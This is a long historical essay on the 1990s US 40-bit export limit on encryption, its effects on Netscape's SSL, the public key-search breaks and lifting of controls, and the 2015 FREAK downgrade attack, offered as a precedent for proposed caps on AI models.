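# The 40-bit limit on exported encryption and its use as a precedent for capping AI models

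## How the 40-bit limit was set and built into the browser, 1992 to 1995

For most of the 1990s the United States government let companies sell mass-market encryption software abroad only if its keys were short enough to break, which usually meant 40 bits. The limit applied only to exports, so Americans could use keys of any length at home. People who write about AI policy cite it as a precedent because it capped what exported software could do, and some proposals would now put a similar cap on AI models.

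### Keys and brute-force search

Encryption scrambles a message with a mathematical procedure, called a cipher or algorithm, and a secret number, the key. In symmetric encryption, both sides use the same key to scramble what they send and unscramble what they receive. An eavesdropper who has recorded the scrambled message and knows the cipher can always try one key after another until readable text comes out. This is called brute-force search, and the defence against it is to have more possible keys than anyone can try.

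A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so an n-bit key has 2^n possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A machine that tests a million keys a second can try them all in under 13 days, and on average it finds the right one in half that time. A thousand such machines can try them all in about 18 minutes. A 128-bit key has 2^88 (roughly 3 × 10^26) times as many possible values, and the single machine would need some 10^25 years to try them all. The government adopted the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Breaking it takes 65,536 times as long as breaking a 40-bit key, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a January 2001 briefing for Congress.

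Symmetric encryption requires both sides to share a key, but a browser and a shop's server that have not communicated before don't have one. Public-key methods such as RSA and Diffie-Hellman solve this problem. With RSA, the server publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages and keeps the private key needed to decrypt them. The browser generates a symmetric key, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it to the server.

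Attackers break RSA by factoring the published number into its two primes, which is far quicker than trying every key, so public keys must be much longer than symmetric keys to give the same protection. In January 1996 a panel of cryptographers recommended at least 90 bits for symmetric keys and at least ten times that for public keys, according to the export lawyers Altman and McGlone in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* (1996). A 512-bit public key is weak by that standard.

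### Why a browser counted as a munition

The fullest account of the rules is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study ordered by Congress. According to the study, advanced cryptography in the United States was used almost entirely by soldiers, diplomats and spies until the 1970s, and the law on arms exports treated it as a military technology. The State Department's Munitions List of goods "inherently military in character" included any software able to keep information secret, whatever the buyer's purpose, so a word processor that could lock a file fell under the same regulations as artillery.

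State's Office of Defense Trade Controls had to approve the export of anything on the list. It had no deadline and could refuse on grounds as broad as the national interest, and no court could review the refusal. The Commerce Department ran a less strict list for "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and, unlike State, had to consider whether buyers abroad could get an equivalent product anyway, a test known as foreign availability. The biggest advantage for a software company was that the government reviewed a product on the Commerce list only once. Every vendor therefore wanted State to rule that its product belonged on that list, which it could request through a procedure called "commodity jurisdiction", or CJ.

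The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications, formally only gave advice. Altman and McGlone write that in practice the State Department relied almost entirely on the NSA to decide which products needed a licence and on what terms. But the department sometimes refused an export that the NSA would have allowed, often when the destination was China.

The NSA's job was to read foreign traffic. Since no law restricted encryption inside the United States, export licences were the agency's only effective way to influence what encryption the rest of the world used. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that they expected to lose the ability to read this traffic in the long run. They wanted to delay that loss and to see what the industry was building, which companies had to disclose when they applied for a licence.

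The government still allowed some trade. Products made only for banking could be exported at any strength, because the government wanted a safe financial system. Software that only checked passwords or detected tampering also went on the Commerce list. Foreign subsidiaries of American firms could usually get a licence for encryption stronger than 40 bits, often DES.

As evidence that the policy worked, its supporters pointed out that much of the traffic intercepted around the world was still unencrypted, and that American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales. The Council agreed that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption abroad. But it also noted that few people used encryption inside the United States, where no controls applied, so lack of interest was probably part of the reason. The major powers also wrote their own ciphers, which American export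 rules could not restrict.

### The agreement of July 1992

By 1992 the export policy was under pressure. *Code Words* (1992), in the magazine Reason, reported that American allies had dropped their bans on cryptography exports after the Soviet collapse, while the NSA kept refusing to let American firms export. Representative Mel Levine of California then introduced a bill to free the export of any commercially available encryption program. The NSA was already negotiating with the Software Publishers Association, the industry's trade body. A mailing-list post of June 23, 1992 reported that the talks had collapsed at about the time they became public, but the two sides reached an agreement on July 17.

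State had been releasing some mass-market programs to the Commerce list since 1990, one case at a time. The agreement made this routine for software that used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key. (The journalist Simson Garfinkel, in *NSA allows encryption*, reported the limit that September as "less than 40 bits", but the National Research Council's list of the conditions gives 40.) The program could not let the user, or any other program, change the encryption or lengthen the key. A public key used to exchange the symmetric key could have at most 512 bits. State then sent the vendor sample data and a key, the vendor sent back the encrypted data, and if it was correct the product qualified automatically. State published these conditions in its own newsletter and not in the *Federal Register*, where the government posts its regulations, so it could change them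 without asking for public comment.

RSA Data Security kept the details of the ciphers secret, neither publishing nor patenting them, "in order to maintain their special export status", according to its September 1992 list of frequently asked questions. Peter Gutmann (1996), who found the passage and posted it to a mailing list, guessed, plausibly, that the NSA did not want foreigners to write full-strength versions. Customers therefore had to trust a cipher that outside experts could not examine. Despite the secrecy, both algorithms had appeared on the Internet by 1996.

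Under the deal, industry officials could meet the NSA twice a year to ask for more liberal rules, Reason reported, and companies still needed the agency's permission to export any other cipher. The limit was still 40 bits four years later.

The National Research Council looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and found none. It concluded that the figure was most likely a political compromise among everyone involved. Many people outside government assumed that the NSA would approve only what it could easily break, and critics told Garfinkel that so short a key would "promulgate a false sense of security". The Council observed that the assumption about the NSA, taken to its conclusion, rules out any agreement, because approval would itself be proof of weakness. That logic is fair, but the arithmetic above supports the critics, and in the summer of 1995 a researcher in France found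 a 40-bit key with borrowed computers.

### A fast track that worked as a ceiling

The 40-bit limit came from the way export approvals were handled, not from a statute. Eric Rescorla (1998), a security consultant who had earlier advised software companies on export settings, wrote on a mailing list that a product with 40-bit symmetric keys and 512-bit RSA keys could get approval on a fast track of 7 or 14 days. The fast track was optional, he wrote, but people in the business understood that a product with much longer keys would not be approved at all, though no official ever said so.

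Altman and McGlone's list of common misconceptions about the rules includes the beliefs that nothing over 40 bits could ever leave the country and that anything up to 40 bits escaped licensing. Both beliefs are wrong, and the exception for banks disproves the first. But none of the exceptions covered a general-purpose program for sale to anyone. Rescorla's description is accurate for such products, and the Congressional Research Service agrees that State did not allow general exports above 40 bits.

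The 40-bit limit was unwritten, but companies kept to it because seeking approval for anything stronger was so risky. Nearly every company that testified to the National Research Council complained that the licensing process was unpredictable. The State Department did not have to explain a refusal, and sometimes could not, because the reasons were classified. No independent body heard appeals. The NSA would discuss a design at an early stage but would not promise a licence for a product that did not yet exist. Even a program with no encryption needed a munitions licence if it had an interface that let users add encryption. A firm with a release date to meet therefore used 40-bit keys, the one length it knew would be approved.

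### The export mode of SSL

Netscape Communications, the maker of the Navigator browser, built the 40-bit limit into SSL (the Secure Sockets Layer), the protocol its engineers designed to secure web connections, later renamed TLS. *The SSL Protocol* (Hickman, 1995) describes how version 2 sets up a new connection.

1. The browser sends the server a list of the ciphers it supports and a random number, the challenge.
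2. The server replies with a certificate, which is a signed document containing its public key, along with the ciphers it is willing to use and a random number of its own.
3. The browser chooses a cipher and generates a 128-bit master key. For a full-strength connection it encrypts all 128 bits with the server's public key and sends them. For an export connection it encrypts only 40 of them, and sends the other 88 in the clear.
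4. Both sides run the master key and the two random numbers through a hash function, a procedure that turns any input into a scrambled number of fixed length. The results are the keys for the traffic in each direction.
5. The server encrypts the browser's challenge with one of the new keys and returns it, which proves that it holds the private key belonging to the certificate.

An eavesdropper on an export connection sees both random numbers and 88 bits of the master key, so only 40 bits are missing. The eavesdropper tries each of the 1.1 trillion possibilities by repeating step 4 and checking whether the browser's first message decrypts to something sensible. That message usually begins with "GET", the standard request for a web page.

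Hickman used a 128-bit key, with 88 of its bits public, to prevent attackers from using a precomputed table. Since so many messages begin with "GET", an attacker could encrypt that word in advance under every possible 40-bit key, store the results, and then break any connection with one lookup. The 88 public bits change with every master key, so a table would have to cover all 2^128 combinations. (Hickman wrote that this would take more atoms than the universe contains. That is wrong by a factor of about 10^40, but the table would still be impossible to build.) American export rules allowed the public bits, which forced an attacker to run a separate search for each master key but did not make any one search harder.

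In December 1995, Freier, Karlton and Kocher (1995) published *SSL 3.0*, a draft of the next version. The last text dates from November 1996, and the Internet's standards body reprinted it for the record as Freier, Karlton and Kocher (2011), *The Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) Protocol Version 3.0*. Version 3 no longer sends part of the key in the clear. Each side derives 40 secret bits and hashes them with the random numbers from the opening messages to produce a 128-bit key. A worked example in Mozilla's archive describes this key as "derived from 40 secret bits". An attacker still has only 40 unknown bits to guess, because the random numbers are public.

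The public key needed a separate solution. The rules capped the RSA keys that exported software could use to exchange a symmetric key at 512 bits, but set no limit on keys used for signatures. Version 2 used the long-lived key in the server's certificate both to exchange symmetric keys and to authenticate the server. If that key had only 512 bits, an attacker who factored it could read every connection to the server and impersonate it until the certificate expired.

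Freier and colleagues divided signing and encryption between two keys. The server uses a longer permanent key, such as 1,024 bits, only to sign. It also generates a temporary 512-bit key, signs that with the permanent one and sends it to the browser. The browser checks the signature, then uses the temporary key to encrypt the secret from which both sides derive everything else. The signature also covers the browser's random number, so an attacker cannot replay an old temporary key in a new connection. Because 512-bit keys were "relatively insecure", the designers advised servers to replace them daily or every 500 transactions.

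Rescorla recalled, with some uncertainty, that Kocher had added the temporary key to make CJ approval easy, even though Kocher thought 512 bits was not good enough. Netscape had earlier obtained approval for an export edition of version 2 that accepted 1,024-bit RSA keys, twice the supposed maximum. Rescorla had heard indirectly, through several people, that the NSA had made a mistake. Because customers took Netscape's behaviour as the standard, competitors then had to seek approval for the longer keys too, and Microsoft apparently got it. The temporary key brought exported browsers back within the 512-bit limit.

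The designers knew the export modes were weak. The document that defines them warns that "40-bit encryption is easily broken" and that software needing strong security should refuse it. Freier and colleagues also foresaw that someone might tamper with the opening messages to make two parties use a weak mode when both supported strong encryption, so they had both sides check a hash of the whole exchange at the end. The weak modes stayed in web software long after the rule ended, and in 2015 researchers found ways to exploit them.

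### Two editions, and why Americans got the weak one

Netscape complied by making two editions of Navigator. The International edition used 40-bit keys. The US edition, sold in a box in the United States and Canada, also offered DES, triple DES and 128-bit RC4, and used 128-bit keys by default when both browser and server were domestic.

The rule did not formally limit the encryption Americans could use at home, but it affected them because most people downloaded their browser instead of buying a boxed copy. Foreigners could download it just as easily, so Netscape put only the 40-bit edition on the Internet. The National Research Council found that by 1996, that edition was much more widely used inside the United States than the strong one.

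Jeff Weinstein (1995), a Netscape engineer, wrote that September that both staff and management would have liked to offer the US edition for download to anyone who could legally have it. But nobody could tell what the law required. If an American company put a program on an American server and someone in Paris downloaded it, it was unclear who had exported it and when. The Council found no official document that answered this. It did find a March 1994 letter from the State Department to one lawyer, in which the department appeared to accept either a server that admitted only American and Canadian machines or a folder whose name changed every few minutes. The letter was not binding on anyone, including the department. Microsoft (1996) did put a free 128-bit version of Internet Explorer 3.0 on its website in August 1996, but users had to know that they wanted it.

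Other companies never made a strong edition because, although writing a second version cost little, marketing, manufacturing and supporting it for years was expensive. About half of the industry's sales were abroad, so a product that could not be exported had to recover its costs from domestic sales alone. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, but the Council expected that many would not bother. It concluded that export controls pushed the big vendors towards a "lowest common denominator" that would pass export review and still sell at home. The FBI conceded in written evidence that the controls "may well have slowed" the sale of encryption products inside the United States.

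The limit affected even people who knew that stronger encryption was available. In January 1997 a user at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote to the university's computing staff to ask for a 128-bit browser. A secure website had just rejected the campus network's copy of Netscape, which was the International edition.

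## How the limit was broken and then lifted, 1995 to 2000

### The key searches

In July 1995 Hal Finney, an American programmer, posted a challenge to the cypherpunks, a mailing list of people who promoted cryptography to protect privacy. He asked them to decrypt an order to Netscape's online shop that he had recorded, which was encrypted in the export mode of SSL. Damien Doligez of INRIA, the French national computing institute, saw that the list's joint attempt would be weeks late and wrote his own search program. He ran it on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at INRIA and two other French institutions, where most of the staff were on holiday. He found the right key after 8 days, having tried a little more than half of the possible keys.

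A subscriber forwarded Doligez's announcement to a security mailing list as *SSL message broken* (1995). Doligez wrote that the exportable protocol was meant to be weak enough for governments to break but strong enough to resist amateurs. "It fails on the second count," he concluded, because many people had access to as much computing power as he did.

Three other programmers, Adam Back, David Byers and Eric Young, had found the key about two hours before him. According to Richard Clayton's survey *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, they had to go through 99.6% of the keys because the right one lay just below the midpoint of the range and they tried the upper half first. When Finney posted a second challenge that August, about 200 volunteers divided the range among themselves over the Internet and solved it in 31.8 hours.

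In January 1997, RSA Data Security began offering prizes for breaking keys of various lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (1997) that he had won the 40-bit prize three and a half hours after the contest opened. He had used about 250 idle campus workstations. The decrypted message read, "This is why you should use a longer key."

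| Date | Key | Machines | Time | Keys per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | Doligez: about 120 workstations, a few parallel computers | 8 days | 850,000 |
| August 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | About 200 volunteers | 31.8 hours | 4.5 million |
| January 1996 | 40-bit RC4 | Andrew Twyman: one graphics computer | Under 8 days | 830,000 |
| January 1997 | 40-bit RC5 | Goldberg: about 250 workstations | 3.5 hours | 28 million |
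| 1997 | 56-bit DES | Volunteers: up to 14,000 machines in a day | About 90 days | 4.8 billion |
| Early 1998 | 56-bit DES | Volunteers: tens of thousands of machines | 39 days | 19 billion |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours | 88.8 billion |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built the last machine in under a year for less than $250,000. It wanted to disprove officials' claim that breaking one DES message would take a multimillion-dollar network of computers months. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, explained that a single machine mattered more than the earlier volunteer networks because it could be used against real secrets without anyone noticing, whereas nobody can hide a search that thousands of strangers have joined.

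A fixed key length gave much less protection as search speeds rose. At Doligez's 850,000 keys a second, trying all 2^40 keys takes about 15 days. At the EFF machine's 88.8 billion keys a second, it takes 12.4 seconds. The machine could test only DES keys, so this is the time for a version of DES with 40 secret bits. The machine was about 104,000 times as fast as Doligez's network, while going from 40 bits to 56 multiplies the number of keys by only 65,536. It could therefore try every 56-bit key in 9.4 days, less time than Doligez's network would have needed to try every 40-bit key.

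Ordinary progress in computers accounts for little of that gain. By the usual rule of thumb, computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, which gives a factor of four in three years. Most of the rest came from chips designed only to test keys.

### What a break cost

Netscape answered Doligez within two days. In its official response (1995), the company estimated that he had used about $10,000 worth of computing to read one message, and pointed out that the next message would take another 8 days. It concluded that 40 bits were enough to protect anything worth less than $10,000, including a consumer's credit card payment. It also told customers to use 128-bit keys wherever they could, and asked for help in lobbying the government to lift the controls. Doligez disputed the $10,000 figure but accepted the conclusion. According to Newsbytes (1995), he wrote on his home page that "the technical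 implications are almost zero", since everyone who understood the details had known that the search was possible.

Netscape's figure lasted less than five months. In January 1996 Andrew Twyman, an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, repeated the search on one $83,000 graphics computer. The computer's maker put the cost at $584 a session, in a press release that Rohit Khare (1996) circulated as *More about last Netscape SSL cracking*. The company divided the computer's price by the 1,095 days in three years and multiplied by 7.7, the average number of days needed to find a key. The press release was an advertisement, and its estimate leaves out electricity and Twyman's time and assumes that the computer is never idle. But Netscape had called its own figure a "ballpark" one and did not show how it calculated it.

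The same month, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, estimated that finding a 40-bit key would cost eight cents. They assumed a $400 card with a chip that its owner can rewire for a particular task, which would find a key in five hours on average. The estimate was theoretical and based on the chip's speed with DES, and RC4 keys take longer to test. They thought such differences between ciphers were worth at most about eight bits, a factor of 256, which would raise the cost to about $20. By Netscape's test, which compared the cost of a break with the value of the message, 40 bits no longer protected a card payment, though a thief still had easier ways to get card numbers.

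### The expert advice of 1996

Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate protection against a well-funded company or an intelligence agency. For new systems they recommended at least 90 bits, because data often has to stay secret for 20 years, and at the usual rate of progress computing would become so much cheaper in that time that keys would need about 14 more bits. They saw no reason to choose shorter keys to save computing, since encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more of it than encrypting with a 40-bit one.

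The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed the controls, had paid for the one-day meeting behind the report. But anyone could check the arithmetic, and the EFF's machine later provided a test. The report predicted that $300,000 worth of custom chips would find a DES key in three hours. The EFF's machine would need 4.7 days on average, making it about 30 times slower per dollar. That error equals about five bits of key length, too few to make a 56-bit key secure.

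The National Research Council was more cautious in its study of the controls, published that May. Its committee included a former deputy director of the NSA and a former attorney general, according to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*. The committee advised that the controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". *NRC Cryptography Report* (1996), the circulated text of the recommendations, describes 56-bit DES as good enough for most commercial purposes and asks the government to make it easily exportable. Tech Monitor reported that the committee also wanted officials to raise that threshold periodically as technology improved. This was sensible, because Blaze and colleagues had already called DES "increasingly inadequate" and the EFF broke it two years later.

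### Ways around the limit

Foreigners could get strong encryption without American permission. Eric Young, one of the three people who found the key before Doligez, co-wrote SSLeay, a free full-strength version of SSL, in Australia. A British company, MarketNet, was running a 128-bit server in 1995. Trusted Information Systems, an American security firm, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, and by the end of 1997 it knew of 281 foreign products that used DES.

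Those counts overstate the competition. The National Research Council noted that the firm had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products for which it had brochures. The brochures also showed that some products were badly designed. One British product accepted a key of a single character, and an Israeli one had a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. The Council did not, however, think that American security products were better on average. A January 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. But American companies had legal ways around the limit, such as selling a program without encryption to a foreign partner, who added it and resold the result.

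Users abroad could also strengthen the encryption in American software. Fortify, a free program that an Australian programmer released in 1997, altered exported copies of Netscape's browser to use 128-bit keys.

Copies of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program by the American programmer Phil Zimmermann, spread abroad over the Internet in 1991, and the government opened a criminal investigation of him. In 1997 his company printed the source code of a new version, the text that programmers write, as a set of books and exported them. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. This was legal because the export rules exempted printed source code but controlled the same text on a disk. Officials recognized this gap in the rules and reserved the right to control print that a machine could scan. In 1998 the EFF used the same exemption and published the design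 of its DES machine only as a book.

### Longer keys in return for key recovery

The Clinton administration first offered to allow longer keys in exchange for a way to read encrypted messages. In August 1995 it proposed easing exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if the makers included key escrow, later called key recovery. Under this system, a third party holds the key or some means of obtaining it, so that the authorities can get it without the user's knowledge.

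On December 30, 1996, the U.S. government made exporters a broader offer in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, took over export controls on all civilian encryption from the State Department. For two years, a company could export 56-bit products if it promised to develop key recovery and submitted a business plan with milestones. The bureau would renew permission every six months only if the company was meeting those milestones. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length.

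The move to Commerce would normally have made encryption subject to the foreign availability test, but President Clinton exempted it. He argued in his order that exports could do harm even if foreigners sold comparable products, and that no court could examine the question without exposing classified information. Most computer companies rejected the key recovery condition, according to The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US*, published a month after the rule.

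From then on the government dropped the condition in stages, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (January 2001) records. In May 1997 Commerce agreed to approve products designed for financial transactions at any key length. For two years banks could also get strong general-purpose products for dealings with one another, if the makers agreed to develop a recoverable version.

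In September 1998, two months after the EFF had broken DES, the administration allowed 56-bit products to be exported to all but seven countries, which it listed as sponsors of terrorism. Exporters needed one technical review and no key recovery plan. They could also sell encryption of any strength to certain customers. The government's outline, reproduced in FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*, lists insurers, health organisations and online merchants, mainly in approved countries, as well as foreign subsidiaries of American companies. An online merchant in an approved country could therefore use full-strength SSL for its customers' orders, but an ordinary user abroad still could not download a general-purpose 128-bit browser.

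That December the United States and its partners changed the rules of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries coordinated controls on arms and dual-use goods. The arrangement had not previously restricted mass-market encryption software, but members now had to review exports of mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. Each country still decided for itself what to allow.

### The end of the limit

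On September 16, 1999, the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to any non-government user outside the seven countries after a technical review. They could export retail products to governments too. Companies and privacy groups criticised the draft regulations. The final version, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on January 14, 2000, and went further on source code. It let anyone post open-source encryption code on the Internet without a review, as long as they sent the bureau a copy or the web address. People who posted such code did not have to screen who downloaded it, so it no longer mattered whether a download counted as an export. Netscape soon offered its 128-bit browser worldwide in 23 languages, as InternetNews reported in *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*.

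The last change of the period came on October 19, 2000, in a rule also called *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). It let exporters ship almost any encryption product to the European Union and eight other countries, including to governments there, as soon as they had filed for review. The bureau adopted the rule to match new European rules that had freed trade among the same countries.

Several controls remained. Most strong products still needed a technical review, and exporters had to report some sales afterwards. Exporters also needed a licence to sell anything other than retail products to governments outside the favoured countries. The new exception did not cover tools for breaking encryption, and the ban on exports to the seven countries stayed in place.

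### Source code as speech

While the government was loosening the rules, it was also defending them in court. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued over the requirement that he get a licence before publishing and discussing an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and later that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a power to stop speech before it happens.

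In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. Officials could refuse a licence on grounds as vague as national security, with no firm deadline for settling disputes and no review by a court. The dissenting judge thought exporting encryption code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people use it to protect their messages and very few to express anything. The same disagreement has since arisen over AI model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work.

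On September 30, two weeks after the administration announced its new policy, the court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. It then sent the case back to the original judges to reconsider under the January 2000 rule, and Commerce told Bernstein that he could post his code. Other courts reached different conclusions. One upheld the State Department's decision to allow the export of a cryptography textbook but not of a disk containing the same programs. In April 2000 another appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but left open whether national security could justify the controls.

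### Why the government gave way

Cheap computing made the 40-bit limit indefensible, but it does not explain why the government stopped limiting key length for most buyers. The NSA could break any key that amateurs could, and officials could have kept raising the limit a few bits at a time, as the National Research Council had suggested. The key searches did discredit the idea that a key length could keep criminals out while letting governments in. By 1998 a small charity could afford to break the 56-bit keys that officials were still offering as a concession.

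The lawsuits added pressure, but the government never lost a final judgment on the export of finished products such as browsers. The May 1999 ruling came four months before the change of policy and may have hastened it, but the ruling mainly explains why the January 2000 rule was so lenient toward open source code.

Lost sales are harder to measure. The software industry cited $160 million in known losses for 1993, while a group of computer makers projected that up to $60 billion in sales of computer systems would be at risk in 2000. The Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It pointed out that there is no record of a lost sale when a foreign customer never invites an American bid, and that people who buy a word processor with encryption usually buy it for the word processing rather than the encryption.

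The industry persuaded much of Congress without an exact figure. A 1999 bill to free most encryption exports had 258 co-sponsors in the House, more than half its members. The administration opposed the bill, two committees rewrote it to allow strict controls, and it never reached a vote. By September, however, the administration had conceded much of what the bill would have required. The rules of 2000 also list European competition as a concern. Commercial pressure therefore seems the best-supported explanation for lifting the limit, helped by the industry's refusal to build the key recovery system that the government's alternative depended on.

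### The case that the limit worked

Intelligence officials had only ever hoped to delay the spread of strong encryption, so defenders of the limit can argue that its end does not prove it failed. The export terms agreed in 1992 kept strong keys out of most American mass-market software sold abroad for more than seven years. The Council agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. Few foreign companies sold ordinary office software with built-in encryption, and most people will not install a separate security program. The delay can also outlast the rule, because companies are slow to replace a product they have built their systems around.

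This is a serious argument, and lists of foreign products do not refute it, because a product that few people use hides little of the world's traffic. The argument is weaker for the targets that mattered most, since the major powers wrote their own ciphers and a determined group could get PGP. The delay also left ordinary users with weak keys, including the many Americans who had downloaded Netscape's export edition.

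No published record shows how many messages the NSA read because their keys had only 40 bits, whose messages they were, or what the agency would have missed had the keys been longer. Clayton wrote in 2001 that major governments had probably run key-search machines for years, but none had acknowledged one before the EFF built its own. The Council's committee believed that people could debate the broad policy without classified information. They could assess the limit's harm that way, but nobody outside the government can tell whether the intelligence justified it.

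## The weak modes left in web software, and the attacks of 2015

After January 2000, American companies no longer had to use short keys in the browsers they sold abroad, but the export modes stayed in web software. In March 2015, more than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates still supported them. Over the next twelve months, researchers published three attacks that used these modes against connections where both the browser and the server supported strong encryption.

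### Why the export modes stayed

TLS 1.0, the 1999 standard that replaced SSL 3.0, kept the export cipher suites. A cipher suite is a named combination of algorithms and key lengths that a browser and a server agree to use. TLS 1.1 dropped the export suites in 2006, but servers and code libraries kept supporting the older versions and their export suites because some old browser might have nothing better. David Adrian, who worked on the measurements for all three attacks, wrote in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016) that the conventional advice to server operators was to support every cipher for compatibility.

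Defaults also kept the weak modes available. Many versions of Apache, a widely used web server program, had a 512-bit prime for export connections written into the code, so operators didn't have to set anything up and had no reason to think about it.

Hardly anyone saw a danger in leaving these weak modes in place. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who helped coordinate the disclosure of the first attack, explained why in his blog post *Attack of the week* (2015). Modern browsers did not ask for export suites, experts believed that almost no servers still offered them, and an attacker would have to break a new key for each connection that did end up in an export mode. The first attack, in March 2015, showed that all three assumptions were wrong.

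### FREAK

The first attack came out of a search for programming errors. Researchers at INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA wrote a tool that sent TLS software its set-up messages in the wrong order, and much of the software failed to reject them. Each cipher suite has its own sequence of messages, and *SMACK* (Beurdouche et al., 2015) traced the errors to programmers who had reused as much code as possible between suites. As a result, some programs accepted a message that belonged to a different suite.

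One such message carried the temporary 512-bit RSA key that SSL's designers had added to satisfy the export rules. An ordinary RSA connection doesn't include this message, but the faulty browsers accepted it anyway and used the short key instead of the server's permanent one.

The researchers called the attack FREAK, for "factoring RSA export keys". The attacker must be able to alter traffic between the browser and the server, for instance on a public wireless network.

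1. The browser asks for ordinary RSA encryption. The attacker changes the request to export RSA.
2. The server still supports export RSA, so it returns a signed 512-bit key.
3. The attacker edits the reply to make it look like an ordinary RSA connection and passes on the signed key. The signature is genuine, so the browser accepts the key and uses it to encrypt the secret from which both sides derive everything else.
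4. The attacker, who has factored the 512-bit key, decrypts that secret.
5. Both sides then exchange the final hash that SSL 3.0's designers had added to expose such tampering. But anyone who has the secret can compute it, so the attacker sends each side the value it expects.

After that, the attacker can read and change everything. The safeguard against weak modes failed because it depended on a secret that the weak key was supposed to protect.

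Step 4, factoring the 512-bit key, took hours, which is longer than any browser waits for a reply. Beurdouche and colleagues put the cost at $100 and the time at less than 12 hours on computers rented from Amazon. Nadia Heninger of the University of Pennsylvania, who did the factoring for the demonstration, needed about 7.5 hours and $104 per key, according to Green. But an attacker could factor a key in advance and use it for days or weeks, because servers did not replace their temporary keys as often as SSL's designers had advised. Apache's encryption module by default made one when the server started and kept it until the server stopped. One reader of Green's post tested 368 servers that still accepted export RSA and reported that 231 of them sent the same key every time.

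The team demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website, which ran on the servers of Akamai, a company that delivers web pages for other organisations. The Facebook server that supplied the code for "Like" buttons was a more worrying target, because an attacker who impersonated it could insert code into any page with the button and steal passwords typed there.

Computer scientists at the University of Michigan had been scanning the whole Internet for servers that accepted export RSA. On March 3, the day of the announcement, they found that 36.7% of some 14 million sites with trusted certificates did. (An earlier estimate in Green's post was 5.2%.) By March 10 the share had fallen to 6.5%, as Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) reported on their tracking website, and a year later it was 1.8%. The first fall was so large because most of the exposed sites belonged to Akamai and a few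 similar companies, which could fix many sites at once. Among the million most popular domains, where thousands of separate operators had to act, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5% in the same week.

FREAK worked against Internet Explorer, Safari, the standard Android browser, the BlackBerry browser, and Chrome and Opera on some systems. Chrome for Windows and Firefox were not themselves vulnerable, but about 7% of the vulnerable visitors to the Michigan team's test page appeared to be using Firefox. According to Adrian, antivirus programs were probably intercepting these visitors' connections and making new ones with faulty code. The team confirmed this for one product, Avast.

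Either of two fixes was enough to stop the attack on a given connection. Software makers corrected the libraries so that browsers rejected a key they had not asked for, and server operators turned off the export suites. The CERT Coordination Center's official notice, *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (Wassermann, 2015), recommended both. OpenSSL, the library used by many Android browsers, had published its correction in January, two months before most people heard of the problem.

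### The price of breaking an RSA key

Researchers could already break a 512-bit key when the export rules ended. In 1999 a large academic team factored one in seven months. In 2009 one person did it in two and a half months on a single machine, and in 2012 another did it in 72 hours on a rented one. Later in 2015 Heninger's group reduced this to under four hours and $75, with software that a non-expert could run.

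Longer keys were much harder to break. The public factoring record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 3, 2026, when Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number (Cook, *New RSA number factored*, 2026, published the same day). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number and published the result as *RSA-896* (2026). Both men used AI coding agents to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Weis's run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). That works out to about 1,100 GPUs running at once.

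These figures give a rough idea of what the old export limit is worth today. The best factoring method, the number field sieve, takes time roughly proportional to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where N is the number to factor. By this formula an 896-bit number takes about 250,000 times as much work as a 512-bit one. If the larger takes 30 GPU-years, the smaller takes about one hour on one GPU. The formula can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even ten hours on one processor is within almost anyone's means.

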